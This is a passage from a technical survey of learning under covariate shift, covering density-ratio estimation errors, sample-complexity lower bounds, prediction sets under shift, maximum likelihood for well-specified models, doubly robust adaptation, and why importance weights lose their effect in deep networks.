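$$E_P[(\hat w - w)^2] = E_P[\hat w^2] - 2E_Q[\hat w] + E_P[w^2]$$

The last term does not depend on $\hat w$, and the learner can estimate the other two from the samples. A third method, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, maximises the average of $\ln \hat w$ over the target sample while keeping the average of $\hat w$ over the source sample at 1.

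### How errors in the ratio carry over

One number bounds the damage from a poor estimate, for weighting and filtering alike. It is the average absolute error under P:

$$\Delta = E_P\,|\hat w - w|$$

For a classifier h that mislabels the set A, the weighted error now has the average $E_P[\hat w\,\mathbf{1}_A]$, so its bias is at most

$$\bigl|E_P[(\hat w - w)\,\mathbf{1}_A]\bigr| \le \Delta$$

*Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* proves this for any bounded loss.

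A filter that keeps each input with probability proportional to $\hat w$ produces a distribution $\hat Q$ whose ratio to P is $\hat w/Z$, where Z is the average of $\hat w$ under P. Total variation distance is half the average absolute difference between the ratios, so

$$\mathrm{TV}(\hat Q, Q) = \tfrac12 E_P\left|\tfrac{\hat w}{Z} - w\right| \le \tfrac12\bigl(|1 - Z| + \Delta\bigr) \le \Delta$$

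The last step holds because $Z - 1$ is the average of $\hat w - w$. A classifier with error $\varepsilon$ on the filtered distribution therefore has target error at most $\varepsilon + \Delta$. If $\hat w$ averages exactly 1, $\Delta/2$ replaces $\Delta$ in both bounds.

Suppose the estimated ratios in the spam example are 4 for private mail and 2/3 for work mail, while the true ratios are 5 and 5/9. Then Δ = 0.2. The filtered sample is 40% private instead of 50%, a total variation distance of 0.1. The earlier filter A has 2% source error, all of it on private mail, so its target error appears to be 8% when it is 10%.

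More labelled examples do not shrink Δ. However, the Δ/2 bound on the bias allows for any set of mistakes, and a tighter limit is possible for a classifier that makes few. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the bias to $\sqrt{E_P[(\hat w - w)^2]\,\mathrm{err}_P(h)}$. For filter A, this is 4.7 percentage points, compared with 10 from Δ/2. If the relative errors in the weights are small enough that $\hat w/Z$ is never below $w/(1+\eta)$, then no input is more than 1 + η times as likely under Q as under $\hat Q$, so the target error is at most $(1+\eta)\varepsilon$, with no added term. If some classifier in H is perfect, weighted training works equally well with any positive weights, even inaccurate ones.

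The number of possible inputs, N, determines how quickly counting reduces Δ. Even if the learner knows P exactly, the errors in its estimates of each input's target frequency add up to Δ. With n samples from the target, the expected error for x is at most $\sqrt{Q(x)/n}$, so the expected Δ is at most $\sqrt{N/n}$. This bound guarantees an expected Δ of at most 0.1 with 200 samples when N = 2, 100,000 when N = 1,000, and about 10¹⁴ when the inputs are all combinations of 40 yes/no features.

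### Sample selection bias

Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, follow the errors through to the trained predictor. In their setting, inputs arise from the target distribution but only some reach the training set. If s(x) is the probability that x gets in, and $\bar s$ is its average under Q, Bayes' rule gives

$$w(x) = \frac{\bar s}{s(x)}$$

The personal computer holds an even mix of work and private mail. Keeping all the work mail and one in nine of the private messages would produce the mix in the corporate mailbox.

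The learner estimates s(x) by dividing the number of times x occurs in the training set by the number of times it occurs in the full unlabelled collection. It needs these estimates only for inputs in the training set. With probability at least $1-\delta$, Cortes and colleagues show, all of them are within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m'/\delta)}{p_0\,n}}$$

of the truth, where n is the size of the collection, m′ is the number of distinct training inputs and $p_0$ is the probability of the rarest input. The weights are proportional to 1/s(x), and inverting a small probability magnifies its error. If B is the largest value of 1/s or of its estimate, an error in s grows by a factor of up to B².

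Next they ask how much a change in the weights can change the predictor. They call an algorithm distributionally stable if its loss on every input changes by at most β times the distance between the two sets of weights. Kernel ridge regression and support vector regression have this property, with β proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the penalty on complex predictors. So the target error after training with estimated weights differs from the error after training with exact weights by at most a constant times

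$$\frac{B^2}{\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m'/\delta)}{p_0\,n}}$$

In a large collection, $p_0 n$ is about the number of times the rarest training input occurs. Raising that number from 25 to 100 halves the bound. With m training examples, the bound for kernel mean matching falls as $\sqrt{B^2/m + 1/n}$. It also contains the condition number of the kernel matrix, which can be very large when some training inputs are nearly identical.

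Cortes and colleagues compared both estimators on nine regression datasets from which they had drawn biased training samples. For counting, they grouped the inputs into the leaves of a decision tree and gave all inputs in a leaf the same weight. Four of the results, as squared error divided by the variance of the outcome, were:

| Dataset | No weights | True weights | Counting in clusters | Kernel mean matching |
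|---|---|---|---|---|
| bank32nh | 0.903 | 0.610 | 0.635 | 0.691 |
| cal-housing | 0.395 | 0.360 | 0.375 | 0.595 |
| cpu-small | 0.682 | 0.477 | 0.408 | 0.531 |
| puma8nh | 0.685 | 0.674 | 0.641 | 0.903 |

Counting in clusters beat unweighted training on all nine datasets, and kernel mean matching did so on five. On "cpu-small" and "puma8nh", the estimated weights also beat the true ones. But the tests favoured weighting, because for each dataset the experimenters tried ten random biases and reported the one where the true weights improved most over unweighted training.

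### Filtering with estimated frequencies

Pagnoni and colleagues prove a guarantee for filtering with counted ratios. Their Theorem 2 covers discrete distributions with finite W and standard deviations below some number s. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw inputs from both P and Q and record how often each value occurs.
2. Draw labelled source examples and keep each one with probability proportional to its estimated ratio.
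3. Run the original PAC learner on the kept examples, with $\varepsilon/2$ and $\delta/2$ in place of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

The proof must show that the kept examples nearly follow $Q$. Among the $N$ inputs that matter, it sets aside those with source probability below $\varepsilon/(2NW)$, which together make up at most $\varepsilon/2$ of the target, and estimates the frequencies of the rest to within a small relative error. By Chebyshev's inequality, all but $\varepsilon/2$ of a distribution with standard deviation $s$ lies within $s\sqrt{2/\varepsilon}$ of its mean, so if the inputs are whole numbers, $N$ is about $2s\sqrt{2/\varepsilon}$. The number of draws therefore grows with both $s$ and $W$.

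The first two steps both depend on W², and both assume that w is at least 1/W, although the theorem assumes only that w is at most W. The second step needs the lower bound to claim that every input survives with probability at least 1/W², since an input survives an exact filter with probability w/W. Without that bound, an input that is common in the source can be absent from the target, and then it never survives. The first step relies on the same bound when it takes target frequencies to be at least 1/W times source frequencies.

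The gap is in the proof rather than the method. The learner needs only enough survivors in total, and when the ratio is known, a fraction 1/W of the draws survive on average, as shown earlier. The first step needs only a small total error in the target frequencies, which takes about $N/\varepsilon^2$ target inputs. If the learner also caps the estimated ratios at 2W, the number of draws grows in proportion to W, up to logarithmic factors.

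The constants in the theorem are very large. With s = 10, W = 5 and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, about 126 values matter, and the formula requires about four trillion draws. By comparison, training on the source to error $\varepsilon/W$ would take about 9,000 labelled examples, even with a class that contains every possible labelling of 126 inputs.

### A lower bound that grows with the number of inputs

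In high-dimensional problems N is astronomically large, and some dependence on it is unavoidable. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, prove that the total sample has to grow with the size of the domain even if a small class contains a perfect classifier for the target. As Pagnoni and colleagues state the result, when every event has at least half its target probability under the source, no algorithm can guarantee target error $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ if the number of labelled source examples plus unlabelled target inputs is below

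$$\sqrt{\bigl(1 - 2(\varepsilon+\delta)\bigr)N} - 2$$

With 40 yes/no features, N is 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$ the bound is then about 812,000.

The hard instance is the earlier one with two constant classifiers and inputs split into two halves, labelled 0 and 1. The split is random, the source is uniform over all N inputs, and a coin toss decides which half makes up the target. The ratio w is 2 on the chosen half and 0 on the other, and one of the two classifiers is perfect on the target. Even a learner that knows how the instance was constructed has to find out which half was chosen.

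If w were known, a single source example from the chosen half would settle the question, so the difficulty is in estimating w. That requires a match, meaning an input that appears in both the target sample and the labelled source sample. Any given pair of source and target inputs matches with probability 1/N, so 406,000 inputs of each kind produce only 0.15 matches on average. One match is enough, and about 1.6 million inputs of each kind give a 90% chance of at least one. The lower bound is therefore within a factor of four of a sufficient sample size on this instance.

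A worst-case bound might reflect only a few freakish problems. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, therefore study a learner's average error over a distribution of problems. For two labels, they show that the error of any learner on a given sample is at least

$$\frac{U^2}{4} + (e^*)^2$$

where U is the average uncertainty, in bits, that the sample leaves about target labels, and e* is the lowest error that any learner could achieve on that sample. In the hard instance, without a match, U is about 1 and e* about 1/2, so the bound is about 50%. Averaging does not help here because the split is already random. It would help if the splits that occur in practice were mostly orderly, for example if a line separated the two halves.

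### Whether the small class fits the source

Pagnoni and colleagues reply that this instance is hard even without a shift, because a learner can only memorise the split. They argue that no one should expect a shift to make a hard problem easy, and that the relevant question is how a shift affects problems that were learnable before it.

The reply holds if "the problem" means learning the full labelling rule. The small class does not fit that rule, because each constant classifier mislabels half of the source.

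But Ben-David and Urner's task is to find a good classifier for the target. Memorising the split until the error is 10% takes about 1.8 trillion labelled examples, while choosing the right constant classifier for the target takes about 3.2 million inputs, roughly 560,000 times fewer, so the two tasks cannot be equally hard. Without the shift, one labelled target example would be enough to choose the constant, so all the difficulty comes from working out which source inputs belong to the target.

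A learner can check from its source labels whether it might face this difficulty. If some classifier in H has source error at most $\varepsilon/W$, its target error is at most $\varepsilon$, and the learner doesn't need to estimate w. In the hard instance, the best source error is 1/2 and W is 2, so the bound on target error is 100%. In intermediate cases, where H fits the source well but not perfectly, the guarantee for an unchanged source classifier can be weak, and a good estimate of w could help a great deal.

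### What smoothness and unlabelled data can do

In the hard instance, nearby inputs have unrelated labels. Suppose instead that inputs with different labels are always at least a distance r apart, and that K cells of diameter less than r cover all the inputs. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest source example, is then right on every input whose cell contains an example. With m source examples, a cell C stays empty with probability at most $e^{-mP(C)}$, so the expected target error is at most

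$$\sum_C Q(C)\,e^{-mP(C)} \le W\sum_C P(C)\,e^{-mP(C)} \le \frac{WK}{e\,m}$$

where the e in the last denominator is 2.718…, and the last step uses the fact that $t\,e^{-mt}$ is never more than 1/(em). For two features between 0 and 1 and r = 0.1, 225 cells are enough. With W = 5, about 8,300 source examples bring the expected target error down to 5%, and the learner needs no target inputs and no estimate of w. With ten features, the same construction takes about 10¹⁵ cells.

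Redko and colleagues list a 2012 analysis by Ben-David and co-authors that replaces the strict gap between labels with a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast the label probabilities can change with the input.

Ben-David and Urner also show that, in some settings, a learner can nearly match their lower bound with a sample made up mostly of unlabelled target inputs. The number of labelled source examples needed then depends on the VC dimension in the usual way. In the hard instance, s source labels and t target inputs give about st/N expected matches when t is well below N, so a large t can make up for a small s. With 1,000 labels, about 2.5 billion unlabelled target inputs give a 90% chance of a match. Once the target sample covers most of its half, a few labels are enough.

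### Why samples cannot certify W

We can estimate w from unlabelled samples, but we can't use them to prove that W is below any given number. For any source and target, W becomes infinite if we move a millionth of the target's probability to inputs that the source never produces. A sample of 10,000 target inputs would then have only a 1% chance of containing one of those inputs.

That change adds at most a millionth to the target error. But a shift that is undetectable from samples can also raise the target error greatly. Let the source be uniform over 2⁴⁰ inputs and the target uniform over a random thousandth of them, so W = 1,000. In about 99% of cases, 5,000 target inputs contain no repeats and look just like a sample from the source. A classifier that is wrong on 0.1% of the source could be wrong on the entire target. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues,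 2010) describes pairs of tasks that a learner cannot distinguish using the training data, although reweighting greatly improves learning in one and badly damages it in the other.

Samples can certify a bound on the ratio when it has to hold only for a limited family of sets. The nearest-neighbour bound, for example, uses $Q(C) \le W \cdot P(C)$ only for the K cells. With the 1,000 corporate and 200 personal messages from earlier, standard intervals put the private share above 8.2% in the source and below 57.1% in the target. The target share is therefore at most 7.0 times the source share, with 95% confidence.

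The family may also be infinite. If it has VC dimension v, n inputs are enough to estimate the frequencies of all its sets at once to within about $\sqrt{v/n}$. For a class H of finite VC dimension, the sets on which two of its classifiers disagree form such a family, and these sets matter for Hanneke and Kpotufe's transfer exponent. But the sample gives no useful upper limit on the ratio for sets whose source frequency is much smaller than $\sqrt{v/n}$, and none at all for sets outside the family. For example, the shares of private and work mail would not show whether all the work mail on the personal computer came from one department.

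### Prediction sets from interval estimates

A learner can account for error in $\hat w$ by keeping an interval for each weight and allowing for the worst case. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Dobriban and colleagues, 2022) does this for classifiers that output a set of labels. A fixed model scores every possible label for an input, and the set contains all labels that score at least τ. The set should miss the true label on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of target inputs, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the data used to choose τ. A higher τ gives smaller sets but more misses, so the method looks for the highest τ it can certify.

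If w is known, the method filters a held-out labelled source sample by rejection sampling. The accepted examples are independent draws from Q, so their number of misses is binomial, and the Clopper–Pearson interval gives an upper limit on the miss rate. The method chooses only one number, and the miss rate rises with it, so the bound needs no ln|H| term. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, 110 accepted examples without a miss are enough to bound the miss rate by $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1 - \delta$.

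If w is unknown, the method uses upper and lower limits for the weight of each held-out example. For a given τ, the worst case assigns the upper limit to each example whose prediction set misses the true label, which makes that example more likely to be kept, and the lower limit to every other example. If all the intervals simultaneously contain the true weights with probability at least $1-\delta_w$, and the binomial limit fails with probability at most $\delta_C$, the guarantee holds with probability at least $1-\delta_w-\delta_C$.

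Park and colleagues get the intervals by training a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs, sorting inputs into ten bins by its output, and counting the source and target inputs in each bin. They tested the method on DomainNet, which has 345 object classes in several picture styles, and on altered ImageNet photographs with 1,000 classes. They set $\varepsilon$ to 10% and ran 100 trials. The table lists each average miss rate followed by the average number of labels in a set.

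| Target | No correction | Source miss rate cut to $\varepsilon/W$ | Filtering, point estimates | Filtering, intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet sketches | 14.2%, 13 | 2.0%, 142 | 9.7%, 28 | 7.8%, 40 |
| DomainNet infographics | 36.3%, 36 | 0%, 345 | 8.5%, 203 | 7.8%, 216 |
| ImageNet, adversarial changes | 9.0%, 5.5 | 0%, 1,000 | 0%, 1,000 | 4.9%, 14 |
| ImageNet, synthetic corruption | 12.7%, 9 | 0%, 1,000 | 0%, 1,000 | 6.1%, 36 |

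Uncorrected sets exceeded the 10% limit in five of the nine comparisons, and sets from interval estimates never did. Dividing $\varepsilon$ by an estimated W, as when training to a smaller source error, was safe but often meant listing every label. Filtering with point estimates also stayed within the limit in all nine comparisons. Its sets were smaller than those from intervals on DomainNet, but it listed all 1,000 labels on both ImageNet targets. Park and colleagues found that calibrating the weights reduced this problem, but that the method met the limit reliably only when it also allowed for uncertainty in the weights. No method produced useful sets for infographics, where a safe set contained more than half of the 345 labels.

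The guarantee depends on the intervals containing the true weights, which the data do not establish. The method assumes that the densities vary within each bin by no more than a smoothness parameter allows. Making the bins small enough for this assumption to be safe would require a number of bins exponential in the input dimension. Park and colleagues instead set the parameter by hand. They found that a broad range of values worked in their experiments, and they leave a rigorous way of choosing it to future work.

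### Unbounded ratios and certificates for learned ones

When w is unbounded, *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) first estimates a bounded substitute, the relative density ratio. This compares Q with a mixture of the two distributions that contains a share α of the target:

$$\phi(x) = \frac{w(x)}{\alpha\,w(x) + 1 - \alpha}$$

The substitute φ never exceeds 1/α. Metelli and colleagues use the same function to shrink weights that are already known. Here the learner estimates φ with a kernel method, cuts off values close to 1/α, and solves for w. The cut-off is needed because αφ(x) is the probability that an input x from the mixture came from the target, and when that probability is close to 1, small errors in it become large errors in w, as they do with classifier odds.

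If w has a finite moment of order k, the root-mean-square error of the estimate under P shrinks as

$$n^{-\frac{\iota}{2\iota+1}\left(1-\frac{4}{k}\right)}$$

where n is the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution and ι, which is at least 1/2, measures how smooth φ is. This error is never smaller than Δ, so it also limits the bias of weighting. The theorem covers every k above 2, but the bound shrinks only when k is above 4. With ι = 1/2 and all moments finite, the rate comes close to $n^{-1/4}$, and halving the error takes about 16 times as many inputs. With k = 8 it takes 256 times as many.

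The second half of the analysis uses the estimated weights for regression. With enough unlabelled data, the predictor converges almost as fast as if w were known. Ignoring constants, $n_f^{\,1+1/(2\iota)}$ unlabelled inputs from each distribution are enough for $n_f$ labelled examples. For 1,000 labelled examples, that is about a million when ι = 1/2 and about 32,000 when ι = 1. These results also assume that the function to be learned is smooth.

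*Anytime PAC-Bayes* (2026) instead trains a neural network to output $\hat w$. The training forces $\hat w$ to average 1 over the source and can also force it to reproduce the target averages of chosen test functions. A penalty on the second moment keeps the effective sample size from collapsing. The learner then uses the weights to train a randomised classifier, which draws a member of H at random for each prediction. PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to such classifiers, replace ln|H| with the KL divergence between the learner's final distribution over classifiers and one fixed before it saw the data. The "anytime" version of the bound holds simultaneously at all sample sizes above a minimum, so the learner can check it repeatedly and stop at any time, with an extra factor of only about $\sqrt{\log\log t}$ after t examples.

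The certificate bounds the gap between the observed weighted error and its average, but it does not cover the bias from errors in $\hat w$. That bias depends on the distance Δ between $\hat w$ and the true ratio, which no one can measure on real data. An estimate can also satisfy the constraints and still be far from the true ratio. In the hard instance with two random halves, the constant estimate $\hat w = 1$ averages 1 and almost exactly reproduces the target average of any test function fixed in advance, although its Δ is 1.

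In tests on normal distributions with a known ratio and on real tabular data, the method had lower target error than unweighted training and older ratio estimators, and its anytime certificate held. The fixed-time version fell short of its stated coverage once. Coverage varied across the data splits with the size of the shift in the label distribution, which the paper attributes to a violation of the covariate-shift assumption rather than a defect in the certificate. Someone with only unlabelled target inputs could not directly detect such a violation.

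## Whether reweighting changes the classifier that is learned

Estimating the density ratio takes data and introduces errors, so reweighting is worthwhile only if it leads to a better classifier. Whether it does depends mainly on the class H. If H can fit the labelling rule, weights make little difference with enough data and can reduce accuracy. If H is too small to fit the rule, the best classifier in H for the source may be a poor one for the target, and the learner needs weights to find the best one for the target.

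### When some classifier fits every label

In the realizable case, the classifiers with zero training error are the same for any positive weights, so the algorithm needs some other rule for choosing among them. Suppose the inputs are numbers, the largest negative example is 0.40, and the smallest positive example is 0.46. Every threshold between the two fits the sample. An algorithm that takes the midpoint returns 0.43 with or without weights.

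A weight of zero does make a difference, because it removes the example. This can discard useful labels, as in Hanneke and Kpotufe's case of two spheres, where every source example would get weight zero.

### When the class is too small

In the two-region example, work mail makes up 90% of the source and half of the target. Suppose 20% of work mail and 90% of private mail is spam. A crude filter assigns the same spam probability to all messages and flags them all if that probability is above one half.

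| Training | Estimated spam probability | Decision | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 27% | lets everything through | 55% |
| Weighted | 55% | flags everything | 45% |

More source data will not correct the unweighted filter, because 27% is the true share of spam in the source. But if the filter can assign separate probabilities to work and private mail, it will estimate 20% and 90% with or without weights, and its error on the target will be 15%.

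Statisticians call the second model well-specified because it contains the true label probabilities, and they call the first misspecified. A well-specified model may still not be realizable, because the labels can be noisy.

Weighting makes estimates less accurate when the model is well-specified. Suppose the share of spam is the same in both regions, so the crude filter is correct. Unweighted training uses all 1,000 source messages equally to estimate that share. Weighted training relies heavily on the 100 private ones, so its estimate is only as accurate as an unweighted estimate from 360 messages.

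### Maximum likelihood without weights

Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. Equivalently, it minimises the average log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. Shimodaira showed in 2000 that, for well-specified models and large samples, no weighting of this loss does better than the unweighted version. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to finite samples and to comparisons with all possible estimators.

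For a model with k parameters and m source examples, they show that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, the excess log-loss on the target is at most

$$c\,\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\bigl(I_Q\,I_P^{-1}\bigr)\,\ln(k/\delta)}{m}$$

where c is a constant and Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The Fisher information matrices $I_P$ and $I_Q$ measure how sharply the average log-loss rises, on the source and on the target, as the parameters move away from their true values. The inverse of $I_P$ determines how accurately the source data pin down the parameters, and $I_Q$ determines how much the remaining errors matter on the target. For large enough samples, no estimator can guarantee an expected excess log-loss below $\mathrm{Tr}(I_Q I_P^{-1})/(50m)$ over a neighbourhood of parameter values. Unweighted maximum likelihood is therefore optimal up to a constant and a logarithmic factor.

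The density ratio does not appear in the bound, so W can be infinite. For example, suppose the source in a linear regression with ten features is a standard normal distribution, and the target is the same distribution shifted by 2 along one feature. The shift raises the trace from 10 to 14, which raises the bound by 40%. The second moment of the density ratio is about 55, which would make importance weighting very noisy.

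A second example uses logistic regression. The source inputs are uniform on a sphere, and the target inputs are uniform on that sphere shifted by a distance r. The two spheres overlap only in a set of probability zero, so no reweighting could turn one distribution into the other. When the shift is perpendicular to the true coefficient vector, the trace is still only of order $k + r^2$. However, the guarantee requires on the order of $k^4(1+r^6)$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor. That is about 7 million for k = 10 and r = 3, although Ge and colleagues say this requirement may not be tight.

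Transfer between separate spheres is possible because the model's formula extends from one to the other, but the formula must also be correct on the target, which we cannot check using source labels. Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are so expressive that they are approximately well-specified. But their theorem also requires an invertible Fisher information matrix and a unique minimum of the training loss. Neural networks with more parameters than examples generally satisfy neither condition.

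For misspecified models, they show that unweighted maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong parameters, while the weighted version converges to the right ones. Their bound for weighted training has the same form, but it requires a finite W and replaces the trace with one that includes $w^2$. In the example where work and private mail have the same share of spam, the trace is 1 without weights and 2.78 with them, the same loss of accuracy as before. They also construct a misspecified case in which no method improves on weighting by more than a constant factor. This result is much narrower than the optimality result for well-specified models, because it covers only specially chosen distributions and classes.

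### Large classes of smooth functions

Kernel ridge regression fits a function from a class that can have infinitely many parameters. It minimises the average squared error plus a penalty, of strength λ, on functions that vary too much. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022) show in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* that, under covariate shift with a bounded density ratio, the unweighted method achieves the best possible rate, up to a logarithmic factor, for a large family of kernels. The learner has to choose λ to suit the shift, but needs to know only an upper bound on the ratio to do so.

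Under a shift, minimising the squared error over the function class is strictly worse than also adjusting a penalty, though this is not so without a shift. The maximum likelihood result therefore does not extend to these larger classes, where the learner has to adjust the penalty. When the density ratio is unbounded but has a finite second moment, Ma and colleagues weight the training examples and cap the weights.

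Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, cover the case where the class does not contain the true function. Let v be any weighting function that averages 1 under the source. Training with v converges to $f_v$, the function in the class that best approximates the true one on the source reweighted by v. The function that the learner wants is $f_Q$, the best approximation on the target. The root-mean-square distance on the target between the trained function and $f_Q$ is at most

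$$\sqrt{G}\cdot(\text{a term that shrinks as } m \text{ grows}) + \|f_v - f_Q\|_Q$$

where G measures the mismatch between the reweighted source and the target. With the exact weights, G = 1 and the last term is zero. With no weights, G is at most W, and the last term stays however much data the learner has. In the crude spam filter, $f_v$ without weights is 27% and $f_Q$ is 55%.

If the class contains the true function, the last term is zero for every v, so the learner can choose weights that keep the shrinking term small. Exact weights may then be a poor choice because large ones add variance. Capping the weights can also help when the class does not contain the true function. Gogolashvili and colleagues show that when w is unbounded but all its moments are finite, a cap that grows at the right rate brings the convergence rate arbitrarily close to the one for a bounded ratio.

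Their simulation used a normal source distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.5 and a normal target distribution with mean 1.5 and variance 0.3, so W is about 360. They fitted two functions with a Gaussian kernel, which produces only smooth functions. Unweighted training with the best λ did slightly better than weighted training when the true function was smooth, but weighting reduced the error when the true function was almost a step. Weighting also clearly helped when they fitted a straight line to the smooth function.

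### Doubly robust adaptation

All the weighted methods so far are sensitive to errors in the estimated ratio. The doubly robust estimator, which *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* attributes to a 2023 paper by Kato and colleagues, reduces this sensitivity by adding a preliminary predictor. It works in three steps:

1. Estimate the ratio, giving $\hat w$, and train a preliminary predictor $f_0$ on the source labels.
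2. Use the predictions of $f_0$ as substitute labels for the unlabelled target inputs.
3. Use the weighted source examples, which have real labels, to correct for the mistakes of $f_0$.

With $n_P$ labelled source examples and $n_Q$ unlabelled target inputs $x'_j$, the final predictor f minimises

$$\frac{1}{n_P}\sum_{i=1}^{n_P} \hat w(x_i)\Bigl[(y_i - f(x_i))^2 - (f_0(x_i) - f(x_i))^2\Bigr] + \frac{1}{n_Q}\sum_{j=1}^{n_Q}\bigl(f_0(x'_j) - f(x'_j)\bigr)^2$$

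If $\hat w = w$, the two terms that contain $f_0$ cancel on average, which leaves the ordinary weighted error. If $\hat w$ is wrong, the average is off by $E_P$ of $(\hat w - w)$ times the square bracket. Let $f^*(x)$ be the true average label at x. Expanding the squares shows that the only part of this bias that depends on f is

$$-2\,E_P\bigl[(\hat w - w)(f^* - f_0)\,f\bigr]$$

The bias contains the product of the two errors, so it disappears if either $\hat w$ or $f_0$ is exact. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* proves that the excess squared error on the target is at most four times the product of the two root-mean-square errors, plus terms that depend on the sample sizes and the richness of the class. If each error shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$, their product shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, so halving the product takes four times as much data, whereas halving either error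 takes 16 times as much.

The theorem assumes that the class contains $f^*$. In that case, unweighted training also converges to $f^*$ when the ratio is bounded, because the mean squared distance from $f^*$ on the target is at most W times that on the source. The method could be more valuable for misspecified classes, where weights are necessary. The bias calculation also holds for these classes, but the theorem does not cover them.

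### From regression to classification error

The results on kernels and on the doubly robust estimator concern squared error, and those of Ge and colleagues concern log-loss. Classification error is different, because a classifier can give the right label with a badly wrong probability. For well-specified models, the upper bounds still carry over in a weaker form. With labels coded as −1 and 1, a learner can fit a real-valued function f and use its sign as the classifier. Gogolashvili and colleagues use the standard inequality

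$$\text{excess classification error} \le \sqrt{E_Q\bigl[(f - f^*)^2\bigr]}$$

where the comparison is with the Bayes classifier. A mean squared distance of 0.0025 on the target therefore guarantees an excess error of at most 5 percentage points. The guarantee improves if few target inputs have label probabilities close to one half. For log-loss, the excess error is at most $\sqrt{2 \times \text{excess log-loss}}$, so an excess log-loss of 0.00125 gives the same 5 points.

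A lower bound on squared error or log-loss does not imply a lower bound on classification error. And when the class does not contain $f^*$, training with exact weights under squared loss gives the function in the class closest to $f^*$ on the target distribution, but the sign of that function may not be the best classifier.

### Why weights fade in neural networks

Large neural networks can usually fit every training label, even when some labels are wrong. Training then resembles the realizable case, except that the network minimises a smooth loss that never reaches zero. Let z be the network's score for the correct label of an example, positive when the network is right. For large z the logistic loss is about $e^{-z}$, and multiplying it by a weight w gives

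$$w\,e^{-z} = e^{-(z - \ln w)}$$

A weight of 256 has the same effect as lowering the score by ln 256, or about 5.5, which is a large change when typical scores are around 5. But once the network classifies every example correctly, training can keep reducing the loss by scaling up all the scores. When they reach 500, a difference of 5.5 has little effect.

Soudry and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers on separable data, gradient descent converges in direction to the maximum-margin separator, the boundary farthest from the nearest examples. This boundary depends only on where the examples are, so reweighting them does not change it.

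Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested whether the same happens in practical networks in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained a convolutional network to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each. They tried 17 weightings of the two classes, from 256:1 to 1:256, each for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected the share of test images that the network classified as dogs, but by the end there was no clear relationship.

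The final networks also tended to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because each of the 17 differently weighted models was a majority vote over nine training runs, which removes some of the random variation.

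Byrd and Lipton weighted examples by class, as one would to correct for a change in label frequencies. Under covariate shift the weights depend on the input, but the calculation above applies to any fixed positive weights.

The weights still had little effect when 5% of the training labels in each class were flipped, and the network fitted the wrong labels too. Fitting every training label therefore does not show that a model is well-specified. The weights can lose their effect even when the network's final classifier is far from the best one for the target distribution.

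The effect of the weights can take longer to fade than training normally lasts. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. Users typically train BERT on such a task for three or four epochs, but with the more extreme weights its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle. With ordinary training times, the weights could therefore still affect the classifier, by an amount that depends on when training stops.

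*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) formally explains why the effect of importance weights fades, in terms of margins and the solutions gradient descent tends to reach. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), weights can still help when training stops after a finite number of steps, because they affect both the margin and the balance between source and target.

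To examine this early phase, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network separated the two common classes by step 40, the common classes from the rare ones by step 150, and the two rare classes at step 183. With weights, it learned all these distinctions more evenly, by about step 70.

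They explain this with a simplified model in which the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to the strength of its signal in the training labels. If the common classes have ten times as many examples as the rare ones, their signal is $\sqrt{10}$ times as strong, so the rare classes take about 3.2 times as long to separate. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class frequency make the two times equal. The final solution is the same with and without weights.

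### Keeping the effect of weights

Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, preserves some of the effect of reweighting because it stops the scores from growing without limit. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, also preserved some of the effect, for reasons they could not fully explain. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. With L2 regularisation, the strength of the penalty determines how much the reweighting matters, but the density ratio doesn't specify that strength, so the learner has to choose it some other way.

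The evidence on regularisation is mixed. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated experiments of this kind and also found that the effect of weighting faded on CIFAR-10. On linearly separable data, however, the decision boundaries after 10,000 epochs were similar whether training used L2 regularisation, dropout or neither. According to the paper, the early benefit of weighting was also too small to support firm conclusions.

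Another option is to change the loss so that the correction grows with the scores. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) reports that Kini and colleagues overcame the ineffectiveness of weights with their vector-scaling loss, which multiplies the scores by a factor that depends on the class. A weight only subtracts a constant from z, whereas this factor scales z, so its effect does not fade as the scores grow.

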